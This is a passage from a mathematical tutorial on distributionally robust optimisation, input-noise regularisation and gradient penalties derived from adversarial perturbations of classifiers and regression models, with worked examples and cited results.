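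For neural networks they derive only an upper bound, in which the product of the layers' norms and the activation functions' Lipschitz constants replaces $\|w\|_*$. Ten layers that can each double a vector's length contribute a factor of 1,024 to this bound, even if the network stretches no input that much. Computing the network's true Lipschitz constant is intractable in general, even with two layers.

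### Squared loss and the Frobenius problem again

The slope of the squared loss is unbounded, so an order-1 budget makes the worst case infinite. Moving a fraction $\gamma$ of the data by $\rho/\gamma$ increases the expected squared error by about $\rho^2\|\beta\|_*^2/\gamma$, which grows without bound as $\gamma$ shrinks. To keep the worst case finite, the transport cost must grow with distance as fast as the loss does, which suggests order 2.

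Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, proved that if only the inputs can move, then

$$\max_{W_2(Q,P_m)\le\rho}\mathbb E_Q\big[(y-x^\top\beta)^2\big]=\Big(\sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}}+\rho\|\beta\|_*\Big)^2,$$

where MSE is the mean squared error on the training data. (They state the budget as $\delta=\rho^2$.) If example $i$ moves by a distance $t_i$, its residual can grow by $t_i\|\beta\|_*$, and the triangle inequality again gives the upper bound. The opponent attains it by making each $t_i$ proportional to $|r_i|$, and splitting examples brings no further gain.

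With a Euclidean norm, this is the Frobenius-ball problem with $\lambda=\sqrt m\,\rho$. For the earlier residuals of 3 and 4, with $\|\beta\|_2=3$ and $\rho=0.5$, the opponent moves the examples by 0.42 and 0.57 instead of 0.5 each.

When the moves are measured in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the dual norm is $\|\beta\|_1$ and the minimiser solves a square-root lasso. The lasso therefore has a second robust interpretation, besides the one that limits the change to each column. Here the opponent may change every feature of example $i$ by up to $t_i$, and only the root mean square of the $t_i$ is limited.

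If the targets can also move, and one norm measures the movement of inputs and targets together, the dual norm of $(-\beta,1)$ replaces $\|\beta\|_*$ in the penalty. For the $\ell_\infty$ norm, this only adds a constant. For the Euclidean norm, the penalty becomes $\rho\sqrt{\|\beta\|_2^2+1}$, which is differentiable at $\beta=0$, so a finite radius no longer sets all the weights to zero unless the least-squares weights are already zero.

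The exact formula depends on the squared loss and the squared cost growing at the same rate. With the logistic loss at order 2, moving a small fraction of the data by a distance $t$ raises the average loss by at most about $\rho^2\|w\|_*/t$, so long moves are no longer worthwhile. The worst-case increase then depends on the slopes of the loss near the data, which differ between examples. *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) finds exact penalties for many losses, but proves that its equivalence cannot extend to any other nonnegative, convex, Lipschitz loss.

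### A gradient norm for nonlinear losses

For small budgets, a penalty is still approximately right for a much larger class of models. Let $\ell(z)$ be the loss on the data point $z$ and $g_i$ the dual norm of its gradient with respect to the data at example $i$. Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, showed that for small $\rho$

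$$\max_{W_p(Q,P_m)\le\rho}\mathbb E_Q[\ell]\;\approx\;\frac1m\sum_i\ell(z_i)+\rho\Big(\frac1m\sum_ig_i^{\,p_*}\Big)^{1/p_*},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1{p_*}=1.$$

To first order, moving example $i$ by $t_i$ raises its loss by $g_it_i$. Gradient penalties come from the same pointwise expansion. The best way to divide the budget among the examples depends on $p$.

| Order | Best use of a small budget | Penalty for each unit of ρ | Value for gradient norms 1, 2 and 5 |
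|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All on the steepest example | Largest gradient norm | 5 |
| 2 | Distances proportional to the gradient norms | Root-mean-square gradient norm | 3.16 |
| ∞ | The same distance for every example | Average gradient norm | 2.67 |

At order 1, the opponent can also exploit regions where the loss is steep but there are no data, so the safe upper bound uses the Lipschitz constant of the loss over the whole input space. Gao and colleagues prove that the largest gradient norm in the sample approaches this constant as the sample grows, provided the data come from a continuous density.

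For higher orders, the error depends on how fast the gradient changes. Suppose moving a distance $t$ from example $i$ changes the gradient by at most $h_it^\tau$, for some $\tau$ between 0 and 1. The error is then at most $\rho^{1+\tau}$ times an average or maximum of the $h_i$, depending on the order. For a loss with a smoothly changing gradient, $\tau=1$ and the error bound is proportional to $\rho^2$. When the order is 2, the bound uses the maximum, so one training example where the gradient changes quickly is enough to weaken the guarantee.

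We can check the approximation on the squared loss of a linear model, where the exact worst case is known. The gradient norm is $2|r_i|\|\beta\|_*$, so at order 2 the approximation is $\mathrm{MSE}+2\rho\sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}}\,\|\beta\|_*$, which omits the term $\rho^2\|\beta\|_*^2$. In the example with residuals 3 and 4, the mean squared error is 12.5, the gradient penalty adds 10.6 and the omitted term is 2.25.

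The omitted term can also affect the optimisation. With one example, $x=y=1$, and a weight $\beta$ between 0 and 1, the exact worst case is $(1-\beta+\rho\beta)^2$, which is convex. The approximation, $(1-\beta)^2+2\rho\beta(1-\beta)$, is concave once $\rho$ exceeds ½. At $\rho=1.2$, it has local minima at both ends of the interval and is lowest at $\beta=1$, whereas the exact worst case is lowest at $\beta=0$. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) makes the general point that gradient penalties can make a convex problem non-convex, and that the worst-case loss is then a convex substitute for them. This advantage largely disappears for neural networks because the original problem is already non-convex.

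### How large the radius should be

One approach is to make the Wasserstein ball large enough to contain the true distribution with high probability. The worst-case loss is then an upper bound on the expected test loss for every choice of weights. But the empirical distribution approaches the true one slowly when there are many features. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues cite a rate of $m^{-1/(d+1)}$ for $d$ features, so with ten features, halving the radius takes about 2,000 times as much data. They improve the rate to roughly $m^{-1/2}$ by placing limits on the weights.

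Blanchet and colleagues ask less of the ball. They choose the smallest radius for which, with a probability of 95% for example, the ball contains some distribution that makes the true weights optimal. It need not be the true distribution. For the square-root lasso with many features, this leads to

$$\rho=\frac{\pi}{\pi-2}\cdot\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha/2d)}{\sqrt m},$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function and $1-\alpha$ is the confidence level. With 1,000 examples, 100 standardised features and 95% confidence, the radius is 0.30. The noise level does not appear in the formula, and in their experiments the resulting predictions were about as good as with cross-validation, which has to fit the model many times.

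Simulations in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* (2026) support the $m^{-1/2}$ rate. Three radii shrink at about this rate: the one that five-fold cross-validation selects, the one that gives the lowest test loss, and the smallest one for which the worst-case training loss exceeds the test loss in at least 95% of trials. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (2026) covers all orders from 2 to infinity, and so connects the square-root lasso to adversarial training. It proves that, throughout this range, one can choose the radius without knowing the noise level. The guaranteed error falls as $m^{-1/2}$ in general and as $1/m$ if the features are not too strongly correlated.

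*Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression* (2026) bounds the regret of the robust fit, the amount by which its loss exceeds the best predictor's, by the sum of a term proportional to the radius and a term proportional to its square. Below a certain radius only the squared term is needed, so halving the radius cuts the bound to a quarter.

Theoretical radii can still be much too large. *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training* (2026) trains neural networks to infer the parameters of a simulator. In one example, validation on held-out data selected radii of around 0.001, while a theoretical bound and a bootstrap estimate, which resamples the data, both gave substantially larger values. Validation took over 1,000 seconds because it retrains the network for each candidate radius. The radius it selects also need not satisfy the conditions of the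 theory.

Conformal prediction is another starting point that takes little compute. It uses held-out errors to set a threshold that new errors will exceed only with a chosen probability. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) converts conformal prediction's correction for sample size into a radius, but the resulting ball may not contain the true distribution. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) proposes learning the ball's centre along with its radius, rather than centring it on the training data as is usual. With a better centre, a smaller ball could be enough.

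Most of these methods address sampling error, which disappears as the data grow, but an attacker's budget doesn't depend on the amount of data. Increasing the number of examples from 1,000 to a million reduces the radius given by Blanchet and colleagues' formula from 0.30 to about 0.01, yet an attacker who can change every feature by 0.3 can still do so. Protecting against that attacker requires a radius based on the attack, even if a much smaller one predicts better on undisturbed data.

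## Random input noise as a Tikhonov penalty

Suppose we minimise the average loss over random input noise, such as sensor error, instead of the worst-case loss. For a linear model with squared error, this gives ordinary ridge regression, with a penalty weight we can compute before fitting.

Add a random vector $\xi_i$ to each input $x_i$. Its entries have mean zero and variance $\eta^2$, and they are uncorrelated with each other and independent of the data. The residual becomes $r_i-\xi_i^\top\beta$, and its average square is

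$$\mathbb E\big[(r_i-\xi_i^\top\beta)^2\big]=r_i^2-2r_i\,\mathbb E[\xi_i]^\top\beta+\mathbb E\big[(\xi_i^\top\beta)^2\big]=r_i^2+\eta^2\|\beta\|_2^2.$$

The middle term disappears because the noise has mean zero. Over $m$ examples the total is the ridge objective with $\lambda=m\eta^2$, so 100 examples and a noise standard deviation of 0.1 give a ridge weight of 1, whatever the targets are. The noise does not have to be small or Gaussian.

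Random noise does much less damage than an attack. Suppose the residuals are 3 and 4 and $\|\beta\|_2=3$. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every feature raises the total squared error from 25 to 29.5, while an $\ell_2$ attack of radius 0.5 on each example raises it to 50.5. With 100 features, the noise does less damage even though the noise vector is typically ten times as long as the attack.

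Noise in the targets adds only its own variance to the average squared error, so it cannot change the best weights. An (1996), in *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance*, reached the same conclusion for weak output noise in neural networks. In An's simulations, input noise improved generalisation on a regression problem and a classification problem.

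### Expanding a network in the noise

For a nonlinear model $f$ with one output, we can expand the output in powers of the noise:

$$f(x+\xi)\approx f(x)+\xi^\top\nabla f(x)+\tfrac12\,\xi^\top H\,\xi,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $f$ with respect to the input. With $r=y-f(x)$, squaring the new residual and keeping terms up to second order in the noise gives

$$r^2-2r\,\xi^\top\nabla f+(\xi^\top\nabla f)^2-r\,\xi^\top H\,\xi.$$

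Averaging removes the term that is linear in $\xi$. Because the entries of $\xi$ are uncorrelated, the average of $\xi^\top H\xi$ is $\eta^2$ times the trace of $H$, the sum of its diagonal entries. The result is

$$\mathbb E\big[(y-f(x+\xi))^2\big]\approx r^2+\eta^2\|\nabla f\|_2^2-\eta^2\,r\,\mathrm{tr}(H).$$

The first penalty is an order-one Tikhonov penalty on the model's slope. The second is the residual times the model's curvature, and it can be negative.

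Linearising the network before squaring drops the curvature term, as happens in the main derivation in Reed and Marks's *Neural Smithing* (1999). An earlier analysis, Matsuoka's *Noise injection into inputs in back-propagation learning* (1992), also contained errors. It explained the benefit of noise as a reduction in the network's sensitivity to its inputs. In *A comment on noise injection into inputs in backpropagation* (Chandran and Matsuoka, 1994), Chandran pointed out an incorrect assumption in the sensitivity formula, and Matsuoka accepted the correction. Grandvalet and Canu's *Comments on "Noise injection into inputs in back propagation learning"* (1995) corrected the 1992 paper's calculations and conclusions.

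Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, attributes the expansion that includes both terms to Webb (1994), in *Functional approximation by feed-forward networks*. Webb had a practical reason to study it, because his training data were noiseless but the inputs would be noisy in use, so the noise-averaged error was the quantity to minimise.

Bishop's printed formula gives the curvature term half the coefficient it should have. For $f(x)=x^2$ at $x=1$ with a target of 0, the squared error under Gaussian input noise is $(1+\xi)^4$, and its exact average is $1+6\eta^2+3\eta^4$. The slope term contributes $4\eta^2$ and the curvature term $2\eta^2$, for a total of $6\eta^2$, but the printed coefficient would give $5\eta^2$. Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011), in *Adding noise to the input of a model trained with a regularized objective*, also give the two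 terms equal weight. The error does not affect Bishop's next step, because the curvature term vanishes there whatever its coefficient.

### Does the curvature term matter?

The same input $x$ can occur with different targets, whose average is the conditional mean $g(x)$. The average residual at $x$ is therefore $g(x)-f(x)$. Without noise, $g$ minimises the squared error. Small noise moves the minimiser away from $g$ by an amount proportional to $\eta^2$, so its average residual is also proportional to $\eta^2$. The curvature term contains this residual and another factor of $\eta^2$, so it is proportional to $\eta^4$. Bishop therefore drops it and keeps only the slope penalty.

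Individual residuals can stay large. If half the targets at some input are 0 and half are 1, the best prediction is ½, and the residuals of ½ and −½ cancel.

This argument shows that the curvature term is small at the minimum. It does not establish Bishop's further claim that the same network minimises the error with and without the term, because the position of a minimum depends on the slope of each term, and a term can be zero at a point where its slope is nonzero.

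A sine wave makes the difference visible. Let the targets be $\sin x$, with inputs spread evenly over whole periods, and consider predictions of the form $a\sin x$. Up to a common factor, the objective is

$$(1-a)^2+\eta^2a^2+\eta^2a(1-a).$$

The last term comes from the curvature. It is zero at $a=1$, but its gradient there pushes $a$ up half as strongly as the slope penalty pushes it down. The best $a$ is $1-\eta^2/2$ with both terms, and $1/(1+\eta^2)$, or about $1-\eta^2$, with the slope penalty alone. For $\eta=0.3$, training with Gaussian noise gives exactly $e^{-\eta^2/2}\approx0.956$, while the Tikhonov penalty gives 0.917, so the penalty flattens the wave about twice as much as the noise does.

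For a smooth distribution of inputs, the two solutions generally differ by $\tfrac12\eta^2$ times the sum of the second derivatives of $g$. Noise itself changes the solution by an amount proportional to $\eta^2$, so the discrepancy is of the same order as the effect of the noise. It vanishes when $g$ is linear, which is why the ridge result is exact. An's description of the noise penalties as "related to, but distinct from" the usual regularisers is more accurate than Bishop's title. Tuning the penalty weight on held-out data removes part of the difference, and in the sine example halving the weight removes nearly all of it.

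The discrepancy also vanishes when the best prediction does not depend on the noisy input. *Conditioning noise is a free regularizer for LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) adds noise to a diffusion model's conditioning input, which normally specifies the kind of image to generate. The fine-tuning target does not depend on that input, so the best predictor has no slope or curvature in the noisy directions.

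### Noise, data and flexibility

Bishop's derivation assumes small noise, a large dataset and a model flexible enough to reach the conditional mean.

The faster the network's output changes with its input, the smaller the noise must be for the expansion to be accurate. Grandvalet, Canu and Boucheron (1997), in *Noise Injection*, observed that averaging over Gaussian noise smooths the loss as heat diffusion smooths a temperature profile. A component of the loss that varies as $\sin(kx)$ is multiplied by $e^{-k^2\eta^2/2}$, which the expansion replaces with $1-k^2\eta^2/2$. At $\eta=0.1$ and $k=10$, the exact factor is 0.61 and the approximation is 0.5. At $k=30$ they are 0.01 and −3.5, so the expansion is useless for a function that oscillates that fast.

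Bishop also proposed to train without noise and correct the weights afterwards by

$$\Delta w=-\eta^2\,H_w^{-1}\,\nabla_w R,$$

where $R$ is the slope penalty and $H_w$ the matrix of second derivatives of the error with respect to the weights. This needs the noise to be small in another sense. In the earlier example of two inputs with a correlation of 0.99, a ridge weight of 0.1 keeps 9% of the least-squares weight in the direction where the data hardly vary, but the correction formula multiplies it by −9.

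With little data, each input usually occurs once, so there are no repeated targets to average. *Staying on the Manifold* (2025) instead justifies dropping the curvature term because the network fits every training target, so the residuals are close to zero. The remaining penalty favours functions that are flat near the training examples, but it does not control what happens between them. Suppose the only training examples are the input-target pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1). The exact best predictor under Gaussian noise is an average of the two targets, weighted by how likely each example is to have produced the noisy input. At $\eta=0.1$ it is nearly flat around both examples and reaches a slope of 25 halfway between them. Halving $\eta$ raises that slope to 100.

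Reed and Marks point out that input noise penalises the network's slope only at the training points, whereas regularisation usually aims for smoothness everywhere. Noise can still help when data are scarce. They trained a network with 671 weights on 31 examples. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 made the decision boundary much smoother, and the network showed no sign of overfitting even after very long training.

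If the model is too inflexible to reach the conditional mean, the average residual is not small. Rifai and colleagues warn that when predictions are too high or too low on average, minimising the curvature term may favour very strong curvature. Consider a prediction that is 1 too high, at a peak with a second derivative of −1,000. With $\eta=0.1$, the expansion gives an average squared error of $1-10=-9$, which is impossible. If the function is exactly quadratic, the true average is 66. The apparent benefit of curvature is therefore partly an artefact of truncating the expansion, which is a good reason not to minimise the two-term formula directly.

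Rifai and colleagues also compared noise with penalties on three sets of handwritten digits. MNIST-binary is MNIST with every pixel set to black or white.

| Training | MNIST error | MNIST-binary error | USPS error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 1.82% | 2.01% | 5.74% |
| Squared weight penalty | 1.66% | 2.20% | 5.6% |
| Input noise | 1.33% | 1.7% | 4.85% |
| Penalty on the Jacobian | 1.31% | 1.65% | 4.85% |

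The Jacobian penalty applies the slope penalty to every output. Its accuracy was almost identical to that of training with input noise, with a gap on MNIST of two images out of 10,000. Both did better than penalising the weights. This suggests that the slope penalty captures most of the practical benefit of noise on these datasets, although the two methods may have learned different functions.

### Cross-entropy

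Classifiers usually minimise cross-entropy, which for a label $y$ of 0 or 1 and a predicted probability $p$ is $-y\ln p-(1-y)\ln(1-p)$. Bishop expanded this loss in the same way and again dropped the terms that average to zero at the conditional mean. The remaining penalty is

$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\mathbb E\left[\frac{\|\nabla p\|_2^2}{p(1-p)}\right].$$

The weight $1/(p(1-p))$ is the average second derivative of the loss with respect to $p$ when the predicted probability is correct. It is largest for confident predictions, but this depends on which output we differentiate. Most networks compute a score $a$ and convert it to a probability with $p=1/(1+e^{-a})$. Since $\nabla p=p(1-p)\nabla a$, the same penalty equals $\tfrac12\eta^2\,\mathbb E[p(1-p)\|\nabla a\|_2^2]$, where the weight on $\|\nabla a\|_2^2$ is smallest for confident predictions.

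| Predicted probability | Weight on the squared slope of $p$ | Weight on the squared slope of $a$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 11 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 101 | 0.01 |

The penalty on the score's slope shrinks as the model becomes confident, much as the adversarial penalty does in logistic regression. In logistic regression the score is linear, so it has no curvature, and the penalty $\tfrac12\eta^2p(1-p)\|w\|_2^2$ is correct to second order even if the model's probabilities are wrong. For the classifier with $w=(3,-4)$ and the input $(1,0.5)$, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises the expected loss from 0.313 to about 0.338.

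For networks with a curved score, *Physiological Noise Augmentation Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Speech* (2026) gives two conditions for dropping the curvature term. Either the network is locally linear in the noisy directions, or the derivative of the loss with respect to the score is near zero because the prediction is nearly correct. With cross-entropy, however, a confident correct prediction does not make the curvature term negligible compared with the slope penalty, because both terms shrink together. When the true label is 1 and $p=0.99$, the derivative has size 0.01, and the weight on the squared slope is also about 0.01.

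### Noise in chosen directions

Real disturbances are often larger in some features than in others. If the noise has covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the penalty for a linear model becomes $\beta^\top\Sigma\beta$ per example, again exactly. The textbook section *Robust approximation* considers a random error $\Delta$ in the whole data matrix $X$ and derives the solution $(X^\top X+P)^{-1}X^\top y$, where $P$ is the average of $\Delta^\top\Delta$. If the noise is uncorrelated across features, feature $j$ gets a penalty of $\sigma_j^2\beta_j^2$, where $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of its noise. Doubling $\sigma_j$ therefore quadruples the feature's penalty, whereas doubling its error limit in the worst-case lasso doubles it. For a network with Jacobian $J$, the slope penalty becomes $\mathrm{tr}(J\Sigma J^\top)$.

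One can also choose the noise to make a model ignore shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere, such as the background in bird photographs. In *Shortcut Invariance*, Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025) encode each image as a list of numbers, using an encoder trained to put separate factors of variation into separate numbers. They assume that shortcuts correlate with the label more strongly than genuine features do. They add noise with standard deviation $\alpha v_j$ to number $j$, where $v_j$ is the absolute correlation of that number with the label, so its penalty is proportional to $v_j^2$.

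Their loss also includes the squared difference between the classifier's outputs with and without noise. This penalty has no curvature term at second order, because it compares the model's output with another of its own outputs rather than with a target.

Pal and colleagues tested the method on data with known shortcuts. In the first three tests below, no training example contradicted the shortcut. "Worst group" means the combination of label and shortcut with the lowest accuracy.

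| Test | Ordinary training | Directional noise |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, colours reversed | 0.0% | 70.3% |
| Hair colour of celebrities, worst group | 27.5% | 58.9% |
| Land and water birds, worst group | 23.9% | 31.0% |
| Tumour slides from new hospitals | 81.6% | 83.3% |

A quarter of the digit labels are random errors, so the highest possible accuracy is 75%, and the result is close to that. Equal noise in every direction did not help, so the choice of direction was essential. The bird result is still worse than random guessing between two classes, which Pal and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of isolating the background from raw pixels. The gain on tumour slides is smaller than the method's standard deviation of 2.1 points.

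The assumption about correlations is the weak point, because a genuine feature that predicts the label well also receives strong noise. When colour carried no information about the digits, the method lowered accuracy by about four points. The theory is also only a rough guide to these experiments, because $\alpha$ was 1 in some digit runs, so the colour coordinate, with a correlation of 0.72, received noise almost as large as the typical spread of such coordinates.

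### Other ways to disturb a direction

Noise is one of several ways to test whether a model uses a feature. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compares penalties for a linear readout $s(z)=w^\top z+b$, where $z$ is a vector of activations inside a network. Let the unit vector $v$ be the direction of an unwanted concept, and let $c=z^\top v$ be the activation's coordinate in that direction, with an average of zero. Changing $c$ by $\delta$ changes the score by $\delta\,w^\top v$, so every squared penalty is a constant times $(w^\top v)^2$.

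| What is squared and averaged | Constant | Value if $\sigma=0.5$ and $\mathrm{Var}(c)=4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the score along $v$ | 1 | 1 |
| Change after adding noise to $c$ | $\sigma^2$ | 0.25 |
| Change after deleting $c$ | $\mathrm{Var}(c)$ | 4 |
| Change after replacing $c$ with another example's value | $2\,\mathrm{Var}(c)$ | 8 |

The penalty's constant is twice as large for shuffling as for deletion, because the difference between two independent values has twice the variance of one. Adjusting $\lambda$ makes all four penalties identical. If some solution fits the task as well as possible without using $v$, minimising the penalised loss with any positive $\lambda$ gives such a solution.

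When a model is trained directly on disturbed activations with squared error, noise along $v$ adds a ridge penalty in that direction only, so the model may keep some weight there if the concept helps it predict. Shuffling destroys the relation between $c$ and the target, so the best weight along $v$ is exactly zero.

The equality between the penalties also depends on the activations being fixed. Fel and colleagues trained a whole image network on bird photographs in which the background perfectly predicted the class. They estimated the background direction from 64 birds, each shown on both backgrounds, and updated it during training. The penalties raised worst-group accuracy from 51.6% to between 93% and 97.7%. With the slope and noise penalties on the last layer, the original background detector still worked almost perfectly. With the penalties that gave the highest accuracy, the detector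 fell to near chance. A deletion penalty, for example, contains the coordinate $c$ itself, so the network can lower the penalty by removing the background from its activations instead of learning to ignore it.

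## From worst-case perturbation to gradient penalty in nonlinear models

When input noise is random, its first-order effects on the loss cancel on average and only second-order terms remain. An adversary can instead choose a perturbation whose first-order effects add up, and these dominate when the perturbation is small. The result is a penalty on the input gradient that applies to any differentiable model but is only approximate.

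### The expansion and its error

Let $g=\nabla_xL(x)$ be the input gradient at an example $x$. Suppose that moving a distance $\|\delta\|$ away from $x$ changes the gradient by at most $M\|\delta\|$, measured in the dual norm. Following the loss along the straight line from $x$ to $x+\delta$ gives

$$L(x+\delta)=L(x)+g^\top\delta+\int_0^1\big(\nabla_xL(x+t\delta)-g\big)^\top\delta\;dt.$$

The integrand is at most $Mt\|\delta\|^2$ in size, so the integral is at most $M\|\delta\|^2/2$. By the definition of the dual norm, the largest value of $g^\top\delta$ for $\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$ is $\varepsilon\|g\|_*$. Therefore

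$$\Big|\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta)-\big(L(x)+\varepsilon\|g\|_*\big)\Big|\le\frac{M\varepsilon^2}{2}.$$

Halving the radius halves the penalty and quarters the error bound. The constant $M$ must be valid at every input the opponent can reach, so a loss that looks flat at $x$ may still have a large $M$.

The gradient now plays the part that the weights $w$ played in a linear score, and the worst perturbations have the same form.

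| Limit on δ | Worst δ to first order | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$, which moves every input by ε | $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$ |
| $\ell_2$ | $\varepsilon\,g/\|g\|_2$, which moves inputs in proportion to the gradient | $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$ |
| $\ell_1$ | ε on the input with the largest gradient entry, with that entry's sign | $\varepsilon\|g\|_\infty$ |

The $\ell_\infty$ perturbation is FGSM. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, derived the whole family. For an $\ell_p$ limit with $p$ strictly between 1 and ∞, the worst perturbation has entries

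$$\delta_i=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\left(\frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_{p^*}}\right)^{1/(p-1)},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1{p^*}=1,$$

and the penalty is $\varepsilon\|g\|_{p^*}$. They preferred the $\ell_2$ version because it treats all directions alike, whereas the $\ell_1$ attack produces a penalty on only the largest gradient entry. That is a reasonable preference for someone who wants better accuracy on clean data. Someone defending against a known attack should choose the norm that matches it.

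Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, derived the same three perturbations from robust optimisation. They also showed that the $\ell_1$ attack can make a digit classifier fail by changing a single pixel.

### Training on attacks or adding the penalty

Both groups computed the worst first-order perturbation $\delta^\star$ for each example and updated the weights on the perturbed example, rather than adding the penalty to the loss explicitly. This procedure roughly doubles the training time.

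To first order in $\varepsilon$, this is the same as a step on the penalised loss. With $\delta^\star$ held fixed, the weight gradient on the perturbed example is

$$\nabla_\theta L(x+\delta^\star)\approx\nabla_\theta L(x)+\nabla_\theta\big(g^\top\delta^\star\big).$$

The last term is also the weight gradient of $\varepsilon\|g\|_*$. Changing the weights changes the best $\delta$ too, but since $\delta^\star$ already maximises $g^\top\delta$, a small shift in it has no first-order effect on the maximum. (This requires the best $\delta$ to be unique.)

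An explicit penalty requires the derivative of the input gradient with respect to the weights. According to *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization* (2016), earlier researchers struggled to compute this derivative and used approximations. The paper gives a backpropagation-style algorithm for computing it exactly and describes Lyu and colleagues' method as a heuristic for the same objective.

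Many people train on the average of the clean loss and the attacked loss. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, pointed out that this halves the penalty:

$$\tfrac12L(x)+\tfrac12L(x+\delta^\star)\approx L(x)+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\|g\|_*.$$

Goodfellow and colleagues' maxout network, trained this way at $\varepsilon=0.25$, therefore had a first-order penalty weight of 0.125.

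To check the equivalence, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Across a range of strengths, training with a gradient penalty gave nearly the same accuracy, gradient norms and vulnerability as training on one-step attacks with the matching norm. Training on PGD attacks gave similar results. But the test attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range, just over one level in an 8-bit image, so the agreement may not extend to larger attacks.

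Shaham and colleagues tested their one-step training on 1,203 perturbed digits that an ordinary network had misclassified. The network classified 80% of them correctly after retraining with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, 77% with $\ell_2$ and 34% with $\ell_1$, and its accuracy on clean digits rose slightly in all three cases. The test digits had been perturbed to fool the original network, which makes them easier for the retrained networks to resist than new perturbations. The retrained networks also did better than the original under new FGSM attacks, but the experiment included no multi-step attack on them.

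### What the first-order penalty misses

For the squared loss of a linear model, we can calculate the error of the first-order approximation, because the worst case is exactly $(|r|+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*)^2$. (Lyu and colleagues considered even linear regression hard to solve exactly, but they allowed several outputs.) The input gradient is $-2r\beta$, so the first-order penalty is $2\varepsilon|r|\|\beta\|_*$, which omits the term $\varepsilon^2\|\beta\|_*^2$. The table uses $\|\beta\|_*=3$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$.

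| Residual | Loss without attack | First-order estimate | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 18 | 20.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 6.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.25 |

The missing 2.25 is the ridge term $\varepsilon^2\|\beta\|_*^2$. It also equals $M\varepsilon^2/2$, since $M=2\|\beta\|_*^2=18$, so the general error bound cannot be made any smaller.

When the model fits an example exactly, the first-order penalty is zero, even though a worst-case perturbation still increases the loss. A penalty on the loss gradient is therefore zero for both the minimum-norm interpolator and an exact fit with much larger weights, although an attack increases the loss of the second model more.

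Logistic regression has the same problem on confident predictions. With a margin of 10, the loss is about 0.00005. If an attack can reduce the margin by 8, the first-order estimate of the attacked loss is 0.0004, but the exact value is 0.13. The slope and curvature are tiny at the original input, and they grow as the attack approaches the decision boundary.

Lyu and colleagues also estimated the second-order term for $\ell_2$ attacks. They replaced the matrix of second derivatives with $gg^\top$, which gives $\frac12\varepsilon^2\|g\|_2^2$. This estimate does not solve the problem, because it vanishes along with the gradient. When a logistic regression model assigns probability 0.99 to the correct class, the estimate is 1/99 of the true curvature term.

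The error matters even more when one uses the gradient to estimate how far an input is from being misclassified. Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, proposed the estimate

$$\frac{\ell_0-L(x)}{\|g\|_*},$$

where $\ell_0$ is the smallest loss at which the model can be wrong. For logistic regression $\ell_0=\ln2\approx0.69$. At a margin of 10 the estimate is about $15{,}000/\|w\|_*$, whereas the true distance is $10/\|w\|_*$. If we instead take the loss to be the best wrong score minus the correct score, the estimate is exact for a linear classifier.

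Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, use a score difference of this kind and also allow for the remainder. Let $\omega(\varepsilon)$ be the most by which the loss can exceed its linear approximation, over all inputs and all perturbations up to size $\varepsilon$. They proved that no attack smaller than $\varepsilon$ succeeds if

$$\varepsilon\|g\|_*+\omega(\varepsilon)\le\ell_0-L(x).$$

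A small input gradient ensures robustness only if the loss is also well below the level at which errors start and the gradient stays small nearby.

This form also covers networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. The gradient of such a network jumps wherever a unit switches on, so no finite $M$ exists. For example, the loss $\max(0,\,10(x-0.01))$ has zero gradient at $x=0$, yet a perturbation of 0.1 raises it by 0.9. Because such a kink can be arbitrarily close to an input, $\omega(\varepsilon)$ shrinks only in proportion to $\varepsilon$, as the penalty does. For real networks, Finlay and Oberman could only estimate $\omega$ by sampling, so the guarantee is approximate. Some training methods limit this remainder directly.

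### Where squared penalties come from

Many gradient penalties use the squared norm, which a fixed attack radius does not produce. Finlay and Oberman derive it by charging the opponent for distance instead of limiting it. If a perturbation costs $\|\delta\|^2/(2\lambda)$, the opponent's best net gain to first order is

$$\max_\delta\;g^\top\delta-\frac{\|\delta\|^2}{2\lambda}=\max_{t\ge0}\;t\|g\|_*-\frac{t^2}{2\lambda}=\frac{\lambda}{2}\|g\|_*^2,$$

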